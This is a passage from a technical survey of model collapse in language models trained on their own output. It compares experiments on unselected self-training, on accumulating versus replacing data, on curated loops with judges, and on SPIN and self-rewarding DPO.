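The losses at a temperature of 0.9 would occur even with unlimited samples. If each model learned the distribution of its training text perfectly, each generation of sampling at that temperature would raise every token's probability to the power $1/0.9$ and rescale. After nine generations the power is 2.58. A token that starts with a probability of 1% against a single rival at 99% ends at about 1 in 140,000. A loop that rewards a model's own confidence has the same effect. Real training is less exact, but a small preference for likely words can remove rare ones far faster than chance does.

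### Constant updates and repeated tokens

In *Collapse of Self-Trained Language Models*, Herel and Mikolov (2024) trained GPT-2 on its own output. Each time the model generated 200 tokens, they updated its weights once to make that text more probable, then used the updated model to generate the next text. They stopped when the output became repetitive or after 1,000 iterations.

Every model ended up repeating itself. In one run, with a learning rate of 2e-5, the text at iteration 50 was repetitive but still coherent. By iteration 100 it consisted mostly of variations on one sentence about a software release, and the researchers stopped the run at iteration 133. The loss on the model's own text fell almost to zero while the loss on Wikipedia text rose. Models collapsed sooner at higher learning rates, and larger models collapsed sooner than smaller ones in a comparison of models with 100 million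 to 1.5 billion parameters.

The settings help explain the speed. Each iteration trained on a single text, generated at a temperature of 0.8, and nothing kept the model close to an earlier version, so a phrase that appeared by chance became more likely in the next text. These iterations are not comparable to rounds of SPIN. The first round of SPIN made about 1,560 updates on batches of 64 pairs, at a fortieth of this learning rate, without generating new text between updates.

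### What happens to sentence structure

Perplexity and diversity scores don't show which features of the language are disappearing. *Self-Training Doesn't Flatten Language — It Restructures It* (Liu, 2026) tracked 17 features over eleven generations, counting the original model, in five models with 124 million to 2.8 billion parameters. In each generation, a model wrote 3,000 texts of 256 tokens and then trained on them for one epoch.

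Liu gave each feature a structural depth from 0 to 3, depending on how much nested grammar it needs. Connectives such as "however" and hedges such as "perhaps" have depth 0, since a writer can insert them almost anywhere. Passives, questions and relative clauses have depth 2, and only the subjunctive has depth 3. In GPT-2's output, connectives more than doubled and hedges rose by 44%, while question marks fell by 92%, passives by 56% and subjunctives by 53%.

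The other models only partly followed this pattern. The table gives the average change in frequency at each depth. The last column is the rank correlation (from −1 to 1) between a feature's depth and how fast it declines.

| Model | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 | Depth 3 | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 124M | +25% | −10% | −47% | −53% | 0.37 |
| Pythia 410M | +252% | +79% | +25% | −71% | 0.61 |
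| Pythia 1.4B | +200% | +50% | +131% | −44% | 0.50 |
| OPT 1.3B | – | – | – | – | 0.56 |
| Pythia 2.8B | +345% | +51% | −3% | +4% | 0.71 |

The claim that deep structures collapse rests mainly on GPT-2, the only model whose correlation could easily be chance ($p=0.14$). In the largest model, deep structures stayed about as common as before while surface markers multiplied. The 131% average rise in Pythia 1.4B comes from parentheses, which increased more than eightfold. Without them, the average rise is 12%. Across all five models, the correlation is 0.54 for depth and 0.23 for a feature's original frequency, so depth seems to matter more than rarity on this panel, though it explains only about 29% of the variation in rank.

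When Liu fine-tuned GPT-2 on fresh human text in every generation as a control, the correlation was 0.04, which supports the view that self-training is responsible. But the correlation averaged only 0.14 across three shorter self-training runs with different random seeds, so it may have been unusually strong in the original GPT-2 run.

The rise in surface markers also depends on how the models generate text. Liu's main runs used a temperature of 0.9, nucleus sampling, a limit of 50 tokens and a mild repetition penalty. In a five-generation test with plain sampling, features at depths 0 and 1 each fell by about 11% and those at depth 2 fell by 26.5%. Deeper structures still declined faster, but hedges and connectives no longer came to dominate the text.

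Some of the measurements are doubtful. All 32 prompts were the openings of statements, which discourages questions from the start. The program that counts passives finds only about 31% of them. Liu puts "walked" at depth 1 and "went" at depth 2, on the grounds that irregular verbs more often appear in embedded clauses, although the past tense does the same job in both. (Moving irregular verbs to depth 1 left the overall result significant.)

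Liu also reports that common measures of complexity rose in GPT-2 even as deep structures declined. Sentence trees grew 45% deeper and the vocabulary became more varied. Liu attributes this to the model chaining phrases together instead of nesting clauses. But embedded clauses per sentence rose by a third, and the paper's example of shallow structure contains several. Longer sentences may account for part of that increase. It is safer to conclude that self-training changes the mix of constructions, and that a single measure of variety or complexity can fail to show the change.

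*Model Collapse as Cultural Evolution* (Guo, Wu and Yiu, 2026) compares the process to how languages change as people learn them from one another. Human learners tend to regularise, replacing inconsistent usage with a consistent pattern, and the models' tendency to do so closely matched human data ($R^2=0.94$). Regularisation might explain part of Liu's GPT-2 result, in which regular past tenses rose by 80% and irregular ones fell by 52%.

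### Differences from the fine-tuning loops

These experiments have no judge to choose the more helpful answer, so nothing pushes the model towards better or longer answers. When the text is a fair sample, the model drifts with the random variation in each sample rather than in a consistent direction. A judge with a consistent preference pushes the model in one direction, much as the biased estimator does in the Gaussian case.

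Training on unselected output involves no rejected answers, so it only makes the training text more probable. DPO also makes rejected answers less probable, so a self-rewarding or SPIN model can change a lot in a single round, even on a fairly small dataset.

The fine-tuning loops also ran for fewer cycles, mostly two to six rounds, compared with nine or ten generations in the experiments on Wikipedia text and sentence structure and hundreds in the Gaussian simulations. With 4,000 samples per round, roughly the number of pairs in the first self-generated round on Llama 2 70B, three generations of Gaussian fitting would remove less than 0.1% of the variance. This figure understates the risk for a language model because its 4,000 answers are spread over thousands of prompts, so an unusual way of answering any one prompt may appear once or not at all. Even so, chance alone is unlikely to explain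 all the variety that Mistral-7B's answers to easy questions lost over six rounds of DPO.

To measure how much variety a model loses without selection, researchers could assign the chosen and rejected labels at random in a self-rewarding run, keeping the number of answers and the loss function the same as in an ordinary run. Any variety lost with random labels would come from sampling and the training method. The difference in lost variety between the two runs would be the effect of the judge.

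## What selection and retained human data change

In the original experiments on model collapse, each model trained on whatever the previous one wrote, usually with no human data left. By contrast, SPIN keeps its human answers in every round, and self-rewarding training uses only the answers that a judge scores highest and lowest. In theory, keeping human data in the training set stops random errors from piling up, even when generated data greatly outnumbers it. Selection can improve a model for several rounds, but it also pushes the model towards whatever the judge prefers, including the judge's mistakes. None of this theory describes DPO exactly.

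### Replacing old data or adding to it

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, compared two ways of using generated data. They either replaced the previous training data with each generation's output or added that output to all the data collected so far, including the original human data.

They worked out the difference for linear regression, where the truth is a set of coefficients $w^*$. The first model fits $T$ examples with noisy labels, and the noise shifts its coefficients by an error $u_1$. The model then writes new labels for the same inputs, with fresh noise, and the second model fits those. If each batch replaces the last, then

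$$\hat w_n=\hat w_{n-1}+u_n,$$

so every generation adds a full new error. If the batches accumulate, the model in generation $n$ fits $n$ batches of equal size, and its coefficients are the average of what each batch would give alone. The first $n-1$ batches average to $\hat w_{n-1}$, because the previous model fitted exactly those. The new batch gives $\hat w_{n-1}+u_n$. The average is therefore

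$$\hat w_n=\frac{(n-1)\,\hat w_{n-1}+\hat w_{n-1}+u_n}{n}=\hat w_{n-1}+\frac{u_n}{n}.$$

The errors are independent, so their squares add up:

$$E_{\text{replace}}=V\,n,\qquad E_{\text{accumulate}}=V\sum_{i=1}^{n}\frac1{i^2}\le V\,\frac{\pi^2}{6},\qquad V=\frac{\sigma^2 d}{T-d-1}.$$

$V$ is the first model's test error, $\sigma^2$ is the variance of the label noise, and $d$ is the number of coefficients. The table gives test error as a multiple of $V$. In the middle column, the old data is still discarded, but the latest model generates as many examples as the accumulated set would contain.

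| Generation | Replace | Replace with a growing dataset | Accumulate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | 4 | 2.08 | 1.42 |
| 10 | 10 | 2.93 | 1.55 |
| 100 | 100 | 5.19 | 1.63 |

More data alone slows the growth in error but doesn't stop it. Keeping the old batches helps because they come from models with fewer errors, and the first batch has no model error.

Gerstgrasser and colleagues then trained small language models on TinyStories, a set of simple children's stories. In each generation they trained a new model from scratch for one epoch. These are cross-entropy losses on held-out stories, where lower is better:

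| Model | Generation 1 | Generation 4, accumulate | Generation 4, replace | Generation 4, replace with growing dataset | Generation 10, replace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2, 9M parameters | 1.82 | 1.74 | 2.39 | 2.18 | 2.91 |
| Same, sampled at temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | 5.82 | – | 9.85 |
| Same, with a fifth of the stories | 2.56 | 2.28 | 3.21 | 2.91 | 3.72 |
| Llama 2, 126M parameters | 1.71 | 1.59 | 2.23 | – | – |

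The loss fell with accumulation, although the regression theory predicts a small rise. This is probably because the model trained for longer, as one epoch on four times as much data means four times as many updates. Training the first model for three epochs instead of one on the smaller set of stories cut its loss from 2.56 to 1.99 without any generated text. The growing-dataset column controls for longer training, and the loss rose in that column, so the old data does protect the model.

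GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 generated TinyStories, so the "real" data was also model output. It still worked as an anchor because, like the UltraChat answers in SPIN, it came from outside the loop and never changed.

Rare details can disappear even when the loss is stable. In a similar experiment with pictures of faces, accumulating data kept the error much lower than replacing it did, but the model gradually stopped generating glasses. It could still reproduce glasses when given a picture of someone wearing them.

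### How much generated data a mixture can hold

When data accumulates, the share of human data shrinks every generation. *How Bad is Training on Synthetic Data?* (Seddik, Chen and colleagues, 2024) instead studies a fixed mixture of $N$ human samples and $n$ samples from the latest model in every generation. Its model learns which token follows a single context by counting. The paper measures variety with $S$, the sum of the squared token probabilities. $S$ is the chance that two samples are the same token, so it reaches 1 when the model always gives the same token.

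On generated data alone, the expected value in generation $m$ is

$$S_m=1-\left(1-\frac1n\right)^m(1-S_0).$$

If $S$ starts at 0.10 and each generation has 100 samples, it reaches 0.46 after 50 generations and keeps climbing. If the developers also keep 100 human samples, the formula for the mixture gives a limit of about 0.11, however many generated samples they add, so a small fixed set of human data preserves nearly all the variety.

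The paper's advice is much stricter than this. Seddik and colleagues conclude that generated data should grow only with the logarithm of the human data to keep the model close to the first generation. For example, with a million human samples and 65 possible tokens, their theorem guarantees a total difference in token probabilities below 0.1 for at most eight generated samples.

That limit comes from the method of proof. Each new model is a weighted average of the first model and the latest generated sample, with a weight of $n/(N+n)$ on the sample. Two distributions can differ by at most 2 on this measure, so the new model can differ from the first by at most $2n/(N+n)$. This bound allows more than 50,000 generated samples in the same example. The theorem's condition is enough to prevent drift, but drift does not necessarily begin when the condition is no longer met.

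Seddik and colleagues also trained small transformers on Shakespeare's text. Later models drifted further from the first generation when they trained only on generated text, but stayed close to it when they trained on a mixture of Shakespeare's text and generated text.

### What repeated selection does

The setups described so far involve no selection among outputs. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Curated Data Provably Optimize Human Preferences* (Ferbach, Bertrand and colleagues, 2024) adds a selection step. A model produces $K$ samples, someone picks one, and the next model trains on the picks. The motivating example is image services that show users four pictures and let them keep one, but the description fits a judge choosing among four answers equally well.

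Write $a=e^{r}$ for a sample with reward $r$. The chooser follows the Bradley–Terry model extended to $K$ options, so sample $i$ wins with probability $a_i/\sum_j a_j$. The expected value of $a$ for the winner is

$$\frac{\sum_i a_i^2}{\sum_i a_i}=\frac1K\sum_i a_i+\frac{\sum_{i<j}(a_i-a_j)^2}{K\sum_i a_i}.$$

The first term on the right averages to the current mean. The second is the gain from choosing, and it grows with the differences between samples. Each squared difference averages twice the variance of $a$, and $\sum_i a_i$ is at most $K$ times the highest possible value $a_*$. If the next model reproduces the picks exactly, this gives

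$$\mathbb{E}_{t+1}[a]\;\ge\;\mathbb{E}_t[a]+\frac{K-1}{K}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}_t[a]}{a_*}.$$

The mean reward rises as long as the rewards vary. It can't rise past $a_*$, so the gains over all rounds have a finite sum, and the variance must eventually shrink to zero. The process ends with only the starting model's highest-reward samples.

The eventual outcome can take a long time to appear. In a hypothetical example, a model invents percentages in 20% of its answers to the Southampton question and admits to having no data in the rest. It writes two answers each time, and when there is one of each kind, the judge is three times as likely to pick the one with percentages as the other. The last column shows what happens if half of every training set comes from the original model.

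| Round | Share with invented percentages | Mean of $a$ | Variance of $a$ | Share with half the original data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 20% | 1.40 | 0.64 | 20% |
| 1 | 28% | 1.56 | 0.81 | 24% |
| 2 | 38% | 1.76 | 0.94 | 27% |
| 3 | 50% | 2.00 | 1.00 | 28% |
| 4 | 62% | 2.25 | 0.94 | 29% |
| 6 | 84% | 2.67 | 0.55 | 30% |
| 8 | 95% | 2.90 | 0.20 | 30% |
| 10 | 99% | 2.97 | 0.06 | 31% |

The mean reward rises in every round, but the variance grows for three rounds before it falls, because the type of answer the judge scores highest is rare at first. Gains speed up early on and slow down later. A run stopped after two or three rounds would show steadily rising judge scores and slightly more variety, even though the answers had become less honest.

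Keeping the original data changes the end point. In the last column, the share levels off near 31%, and both kinds of answer remain. The mean reward also levels off, although the judge still has varied answers to choose from, so a plateau in such a loop doesn't mean that the answers have become alike.

Ferbach and colleagues prove a limit on how far the mixed loop can move. Choosing from $K$ samples can multiply any sample's probability by at most $K$. If the picks make up a share $q$ of the training data and $q$ is below $1/K$, no sample becomes more than $(1-q)/(1-qK)$ times as likely as it was originally. With four candidates and picks making up a fifth of the data, that factor is 4. The example in the table narrowly fails the condition but is still stable, so the proof doesn't cover every stable case.

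They also ran the loop on an image generator for ten rounds. When the reward was a classifier's probability that a picture showed an aeroplane, the generator ended up making almost only aeroplanes. Another test rewarded the classifier's confidence, whatever the class. The classifier was more confident about some classes, and the generator made more of those every round. When original pictures made up two thirds of the training data, the proportions stayed roughly even and the reward still rose a little before levelling off.

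*Self-Consuming Generative Models with Adversarially Curated Data* (2025) found that a limited amount of real data did not protect an image generator when someone deliberately picked harmful training samples.

### Judges with consistent errors

A judge can help without being very accurate. Feng, Dohmatob and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Model Collapse*, studied a simple classifier that trains on generated labels after a verifier has removed some of them. Suppose a share $p$ of the labels is wrong, and the verifier accepts a share $\phi$ of the right ones and $\psi$ of the wrong ones. Right labels outnumber wrong ones in the accepted data when $(1-p)\phi>p\psi$, which means

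$$p<p_*=\frac{1}{1+\psi/\phi}.$$

With unlimited data, the classifier learns the majority label among the examples the verifier accepts. It is always right if the share of wrong labels before selection is below $p_*$, and always wrong if that share is above $p_*$. A verifier that accepts 90% of right labels and 50% of wrong ones gives $p_*=64\%$, so the classifier can be right even when 60% of the original labels are wrong.

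A language model that samples its answers changes more gradually, as in the earlier example of ordinary and trick questions. A model that starts with only 30% of its answers right is beyond the classifier's breaking point, but with this verifier it would rise to 44% and then 58%.

A model's own confidence can be a poor verifier of its outputs. Feng and colleagues trained a transformer to compute the eigenvalues of small matrices, a task with a checkable answer. Its single best guess was right within 1% in 20.2% of cases. Among 50 candidates from beam search, at least one was right in 60.4% of cases, but the candidate with the highest model probability was right in only 19.2%. On news summaries by Llama 2, however, using Llama 2 to select its own training examples worked better than using the stronger Llama 3, so a more capable model isn't automatically a better judge of another model's text.

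Yi, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Escaping Model Collapse via Synthetic Data Verification*, studied where a loop with an imperfect verifier ends up, again using linear regression. Their verifier uses its own estimate of the right coefficients, $\theta_c$, and accepts a generated example only if the label is close enough to what $\theta_c$ predicts. If the model's predictions lie to one side of $\theta_c$'s, the verifier rejects more of the labels on the side farther from $\theta_c$'s prediction, so training on the accepted examples moves the next model towards $\theta_c$. Once the model reaches $\theta_c$, the verifier rejects equally from both sides and no longer shifts the model. Yi and colleagues prove that the loop converges to $\theta_c$. A stricter verifier changes how fast the loop converges, but it still converges to $\theta_c$.

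Suppose that 60% of commuters in a town drive, the verifier's estimate is 64%, and each round halves the gap between the model's estimate and the verifier's.

| Round | First model's estimate | Error | Second model's estimate | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 70% | 10 | 57% | 3 |
| 1 | 67% | 7 | 60.5% | 0.5 |
| 2 | 65.5% | 5.5 | 62.3% | 2.3 |
| 3 | 64.8% | 4.8 | 63.1% | 3.1 |
| Limit | 64% | 4 | 64% | 4 |

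The first model improves and levels off. The second improves for one round, then gets worse and ends up further from the truth than it began, even though the verifier and procedure are the same. Several small models in self-rewarding training also peaked after one or two rounds, and the second model shows another way such a peak can occur without the judge getting worse.

A verifier can produce large gains by supplying information the model lacks. Yi and colleagues started with an image model trained on only 500 handwritten digits. After 40 rounds of training on filtered output, its digits looked similar to those of a model trained on all 60,000 real images, while training on unfiltered output severely degraded the results. In self-rewarding training, the judge is the model itself, so it can add only information the model already has but doesn't yet use when it writes.

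Some preferences have no centre to converge to. A judge that always likes the longer of two answers keeps pushing however long the answers become. The regression formula shows how little accumulation helps here. If selection shifts every generated batch by the same amount $b$, then $b$ takes the place of the random error $u_n$, and the total shift is

$$b\left(\frac12+\frac13+\cdots+\frac1n\right).$$

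This is $1.1b$ after four generations and $4.2b$ after 100, and it has no upper limit. Replacing the data is much worse, with $3b$ and $99b$. If half of every training set is human data, the shift never exceeds $b$. So against a biased judge, developers need to keep the share of human data from shrinking. (Gerstgrasser and colleagues left selection by people to future work, so this is an extension of their result.)

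All these judges stay fixed. *Self-Consuming Generative Models with Co-Evolving Human Preferences* (2026) lets preferences change along with the model, as users' tastes adapt to what they see. Such users are closer to a judge inside the loop than a fixed reward is, though not identical to one. The paper identifies preference drift and loss of diversity as risks, and treats the choice of reference data as a way to steer where the loop ends.

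### How SPIN and self-rewarding training compare

| | Experiments on unselected output | SPIN | Self-rewarding training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outside answers in each round | None, or a retained share | Every chosen answer | None after the seed stage |
| Who selects | Nobody | Nobody, since the human answer always wins | The model itself |
| Rejected answers | None | The model's own | The model's own |
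| Each model starts from | A fresh or original model, in most experiments | The previous round's model | The previous round's model |
| Usual number of cycles | 5–10 | 4–5 | 2–4 |

SPIN looks very safe by the standards of collapse theory. It uses generated answers only as rejected examples, so the model never learns to imitate them. Chance omissions in one model's output therefore can't pass to the next model the way they can when each model is trained to imitate the previous one's output. If SPIN trained on the chosen answers alone, it would be ordinary fine-tuning on a fixed dataset.

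The protection is weaker than it looks, though, because the theorems about retained data assume that the model fits that data, which SPIN's loss doesn't require. In Wang, Chen and colleagues' run, the human answers became less probable. The loss favoured human answers over the model's own but didn't hold the model to the human distribution, which could allow the falls and swings that later groups saw with SPIN. The SPACE loss, which penalises any drop in the probability of a human answer, comes closer to what the theorems assume.

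Self-rewarding training matches the replacement setting. In the Llama 2 70B run, M3 was trained only on preference pairs from M2, without the pairs used to train M2. Each round added new prompts from outside, but prompts determine what the model talks about, not how it answers. Only the starting model's weights constrained the answers. In Ferbach and colleagues' theory, the starting model determines which answers are available at the end, but nothing pulls later models back towards it.

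Developers can anchor training by mixing old data into every round. DICE did this with its original preference pairs, yet both models still got worse in the third round. Because DICE picked from 16 answers, the stability guarantee for curated data would apply only if generated examples made up less than about 6% of the total, and they made up at least half. The original pairs may also have lost most of their value after the model had trained on them several times. *TPMM-DPO* instead used an average of all earlier models as the reference model. This resembles accumulating models rather than data, and it prevented the third-round decline.

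### Where the theory stops applying

Most of the theorems concern what happens after very many generations. Over four generations, the regression error grows to $4V$ with replacement and $1.42V$ with accumulation, and both may be tiny if $V$ is tiny. Selection can also take several rounds to make a favoured answer common.

But a round of DPO can do far more than a round of curation. Ferbach and colleagues show that with very many candidates, $t$ ideal rounds of curation have the same effect as one ideal round of reward maximisation with $\beta=1/t$. On the same reward scale, one ideal round at $\beta=0.1$, the usual setting in these experiments, equals ten rounds of their loop, and three rounds equal thirty. Real training stops well short of the ideal, so the counts can't be converted directly, but stopping after three rounds still offers little reassurance.

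The rejected answers account for part of this difference. In the curated loop, the next model is trained only on the winners, and with four candidates no answer can become more than four times as likely in one round. DPO also lowers the probability of the losers and has no such cap. It can make both answers in a pair less probable and shift the lost probability to text that nobody judged, a case the curation theorems don't cover.

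Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a new model from scratch each time, so no model had knowledge that was missing from its training data. A fine-tuned model keeps most of what it learned in pre-training, including facts that never appear in the preference pairs, so it is less likely to lose rare knowledge wholesale over a few rounds. But it also keeps habits from earlier rounds after developers have discarded the data that caused them.

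Narrowing in the fine-tuning loops also has a different main cause, which is selection rather than sampling error. A larger dataset reduces sampling error but makes selection more reliable, so it can speed up the narrowing, as it did when Mistral-7B wrote more answers to each question. In Song and colleagues' experiments, sampling error was always present, but coverage fell only when a model checked the training answers, which also points to the judge as the cause. Generating more data, the standard protection against random error, therefore does not correct for a biased judge.

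### Whether any of this is model collapse

Schaeffer and colleagues argue that the term has become too loose to settle such questions. Their eight definitions fall into three families, concerning error on real data, changes in the shape of the distribution, and the value of additional data. They show that even the Gaussian example mixes them. The expected distance from the original distribution grows without limit because the mean wanders off, and the shrinking variance has nothing to do with it. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* gives a second case, in which the mean is known and each generation estimates only the variance. The expected squared error is

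$$\left[\left(1+\frac2n\right)^T-1\right]\sigma^4,$$

which grows without limit because of a few extreme runs, while the variance in almost every run goes to zero. The same loop collapses under two definitions for opposite reasons.

Schaeffer and colleagues also think the most alarming forecasts rest on unrealistic assumptions. Developers keep existing data after training a model, so generated text adds to human text instead of replacing it. Under the simplest counting model, the number of generations before only one outcome remains grows in proportion to the dataset's size times its entropy. With roughly a quadrillion tokens of public text, humanity could train trillions of models before noticing this collapse. They expect some rare data and some kinds of text to disappear, which they consider a real harm. Two of the four researchers also worked on *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, so their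 argument relies partly on their own results.

Schaeffer and colleagues' argument is about pre-training and only partly applies to self-rewarding training. Developers discard the old pairs in self-rewarding training, so the assumption that Schaeffer and colleagues call unrealistic is standard practice there. Their argument about time also fails, because it is based on how long chance takes to remove an outcome, and a judge removes outcomes much faster. However, the fine-tuning loops start each model from its predecessor's weights, which they point out leading developers don't do in pre-training. This keeps each model close to the last and makes sudden failure less likely.

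The table sets their eight definitions against the closest results from the fine-tuning loops.

| Definition | Closest result | Does it qualify? |
|---|---|---|
| Large rise in error on real data | Llama 3 8B ended almost 12 points below its start after five self-rewarding rounds | Only if benchmark scores count |
| Any rise in error on real data | Human answers became less probable in a SPIN run | Yes, at least on the training data |
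| Error that grows without limit | The longest runs had five or six rounds | Unknown |
| Variety shrinking to zero | Mistral-7B lost about half its variety on easy questions | Falling, but far from zero |
| Changed scaling law | None | Not tested |
| Whole kinds of data lost or blended together | Coverage fell when a model checked its own answers | Possibly |
| Rare data lost | The same fall in coverage | Possibly |
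| Output unlike any real data | OpenChat's answers turned into lists that repeated themselves | Yes, in some runs |

The strictest useful sense of "collapse", in the seventh row, is a progressive loss that starts with rare cases, and the evidence for it is indirect. Coverage shows that some correct answers stopped appearing within a given number of tries. It doesn't show whether those answers were rare in human writing, or whether the model had lost them or only stopped producing them, like the glasses in the generated faces. Researchers could test this by measuring, after every round, the probability the model assigns to a fixed set of human answers about common and obscure subjects. If the probabilities for obscure subjects fell first and kept falling, that would be collapse in this sense.
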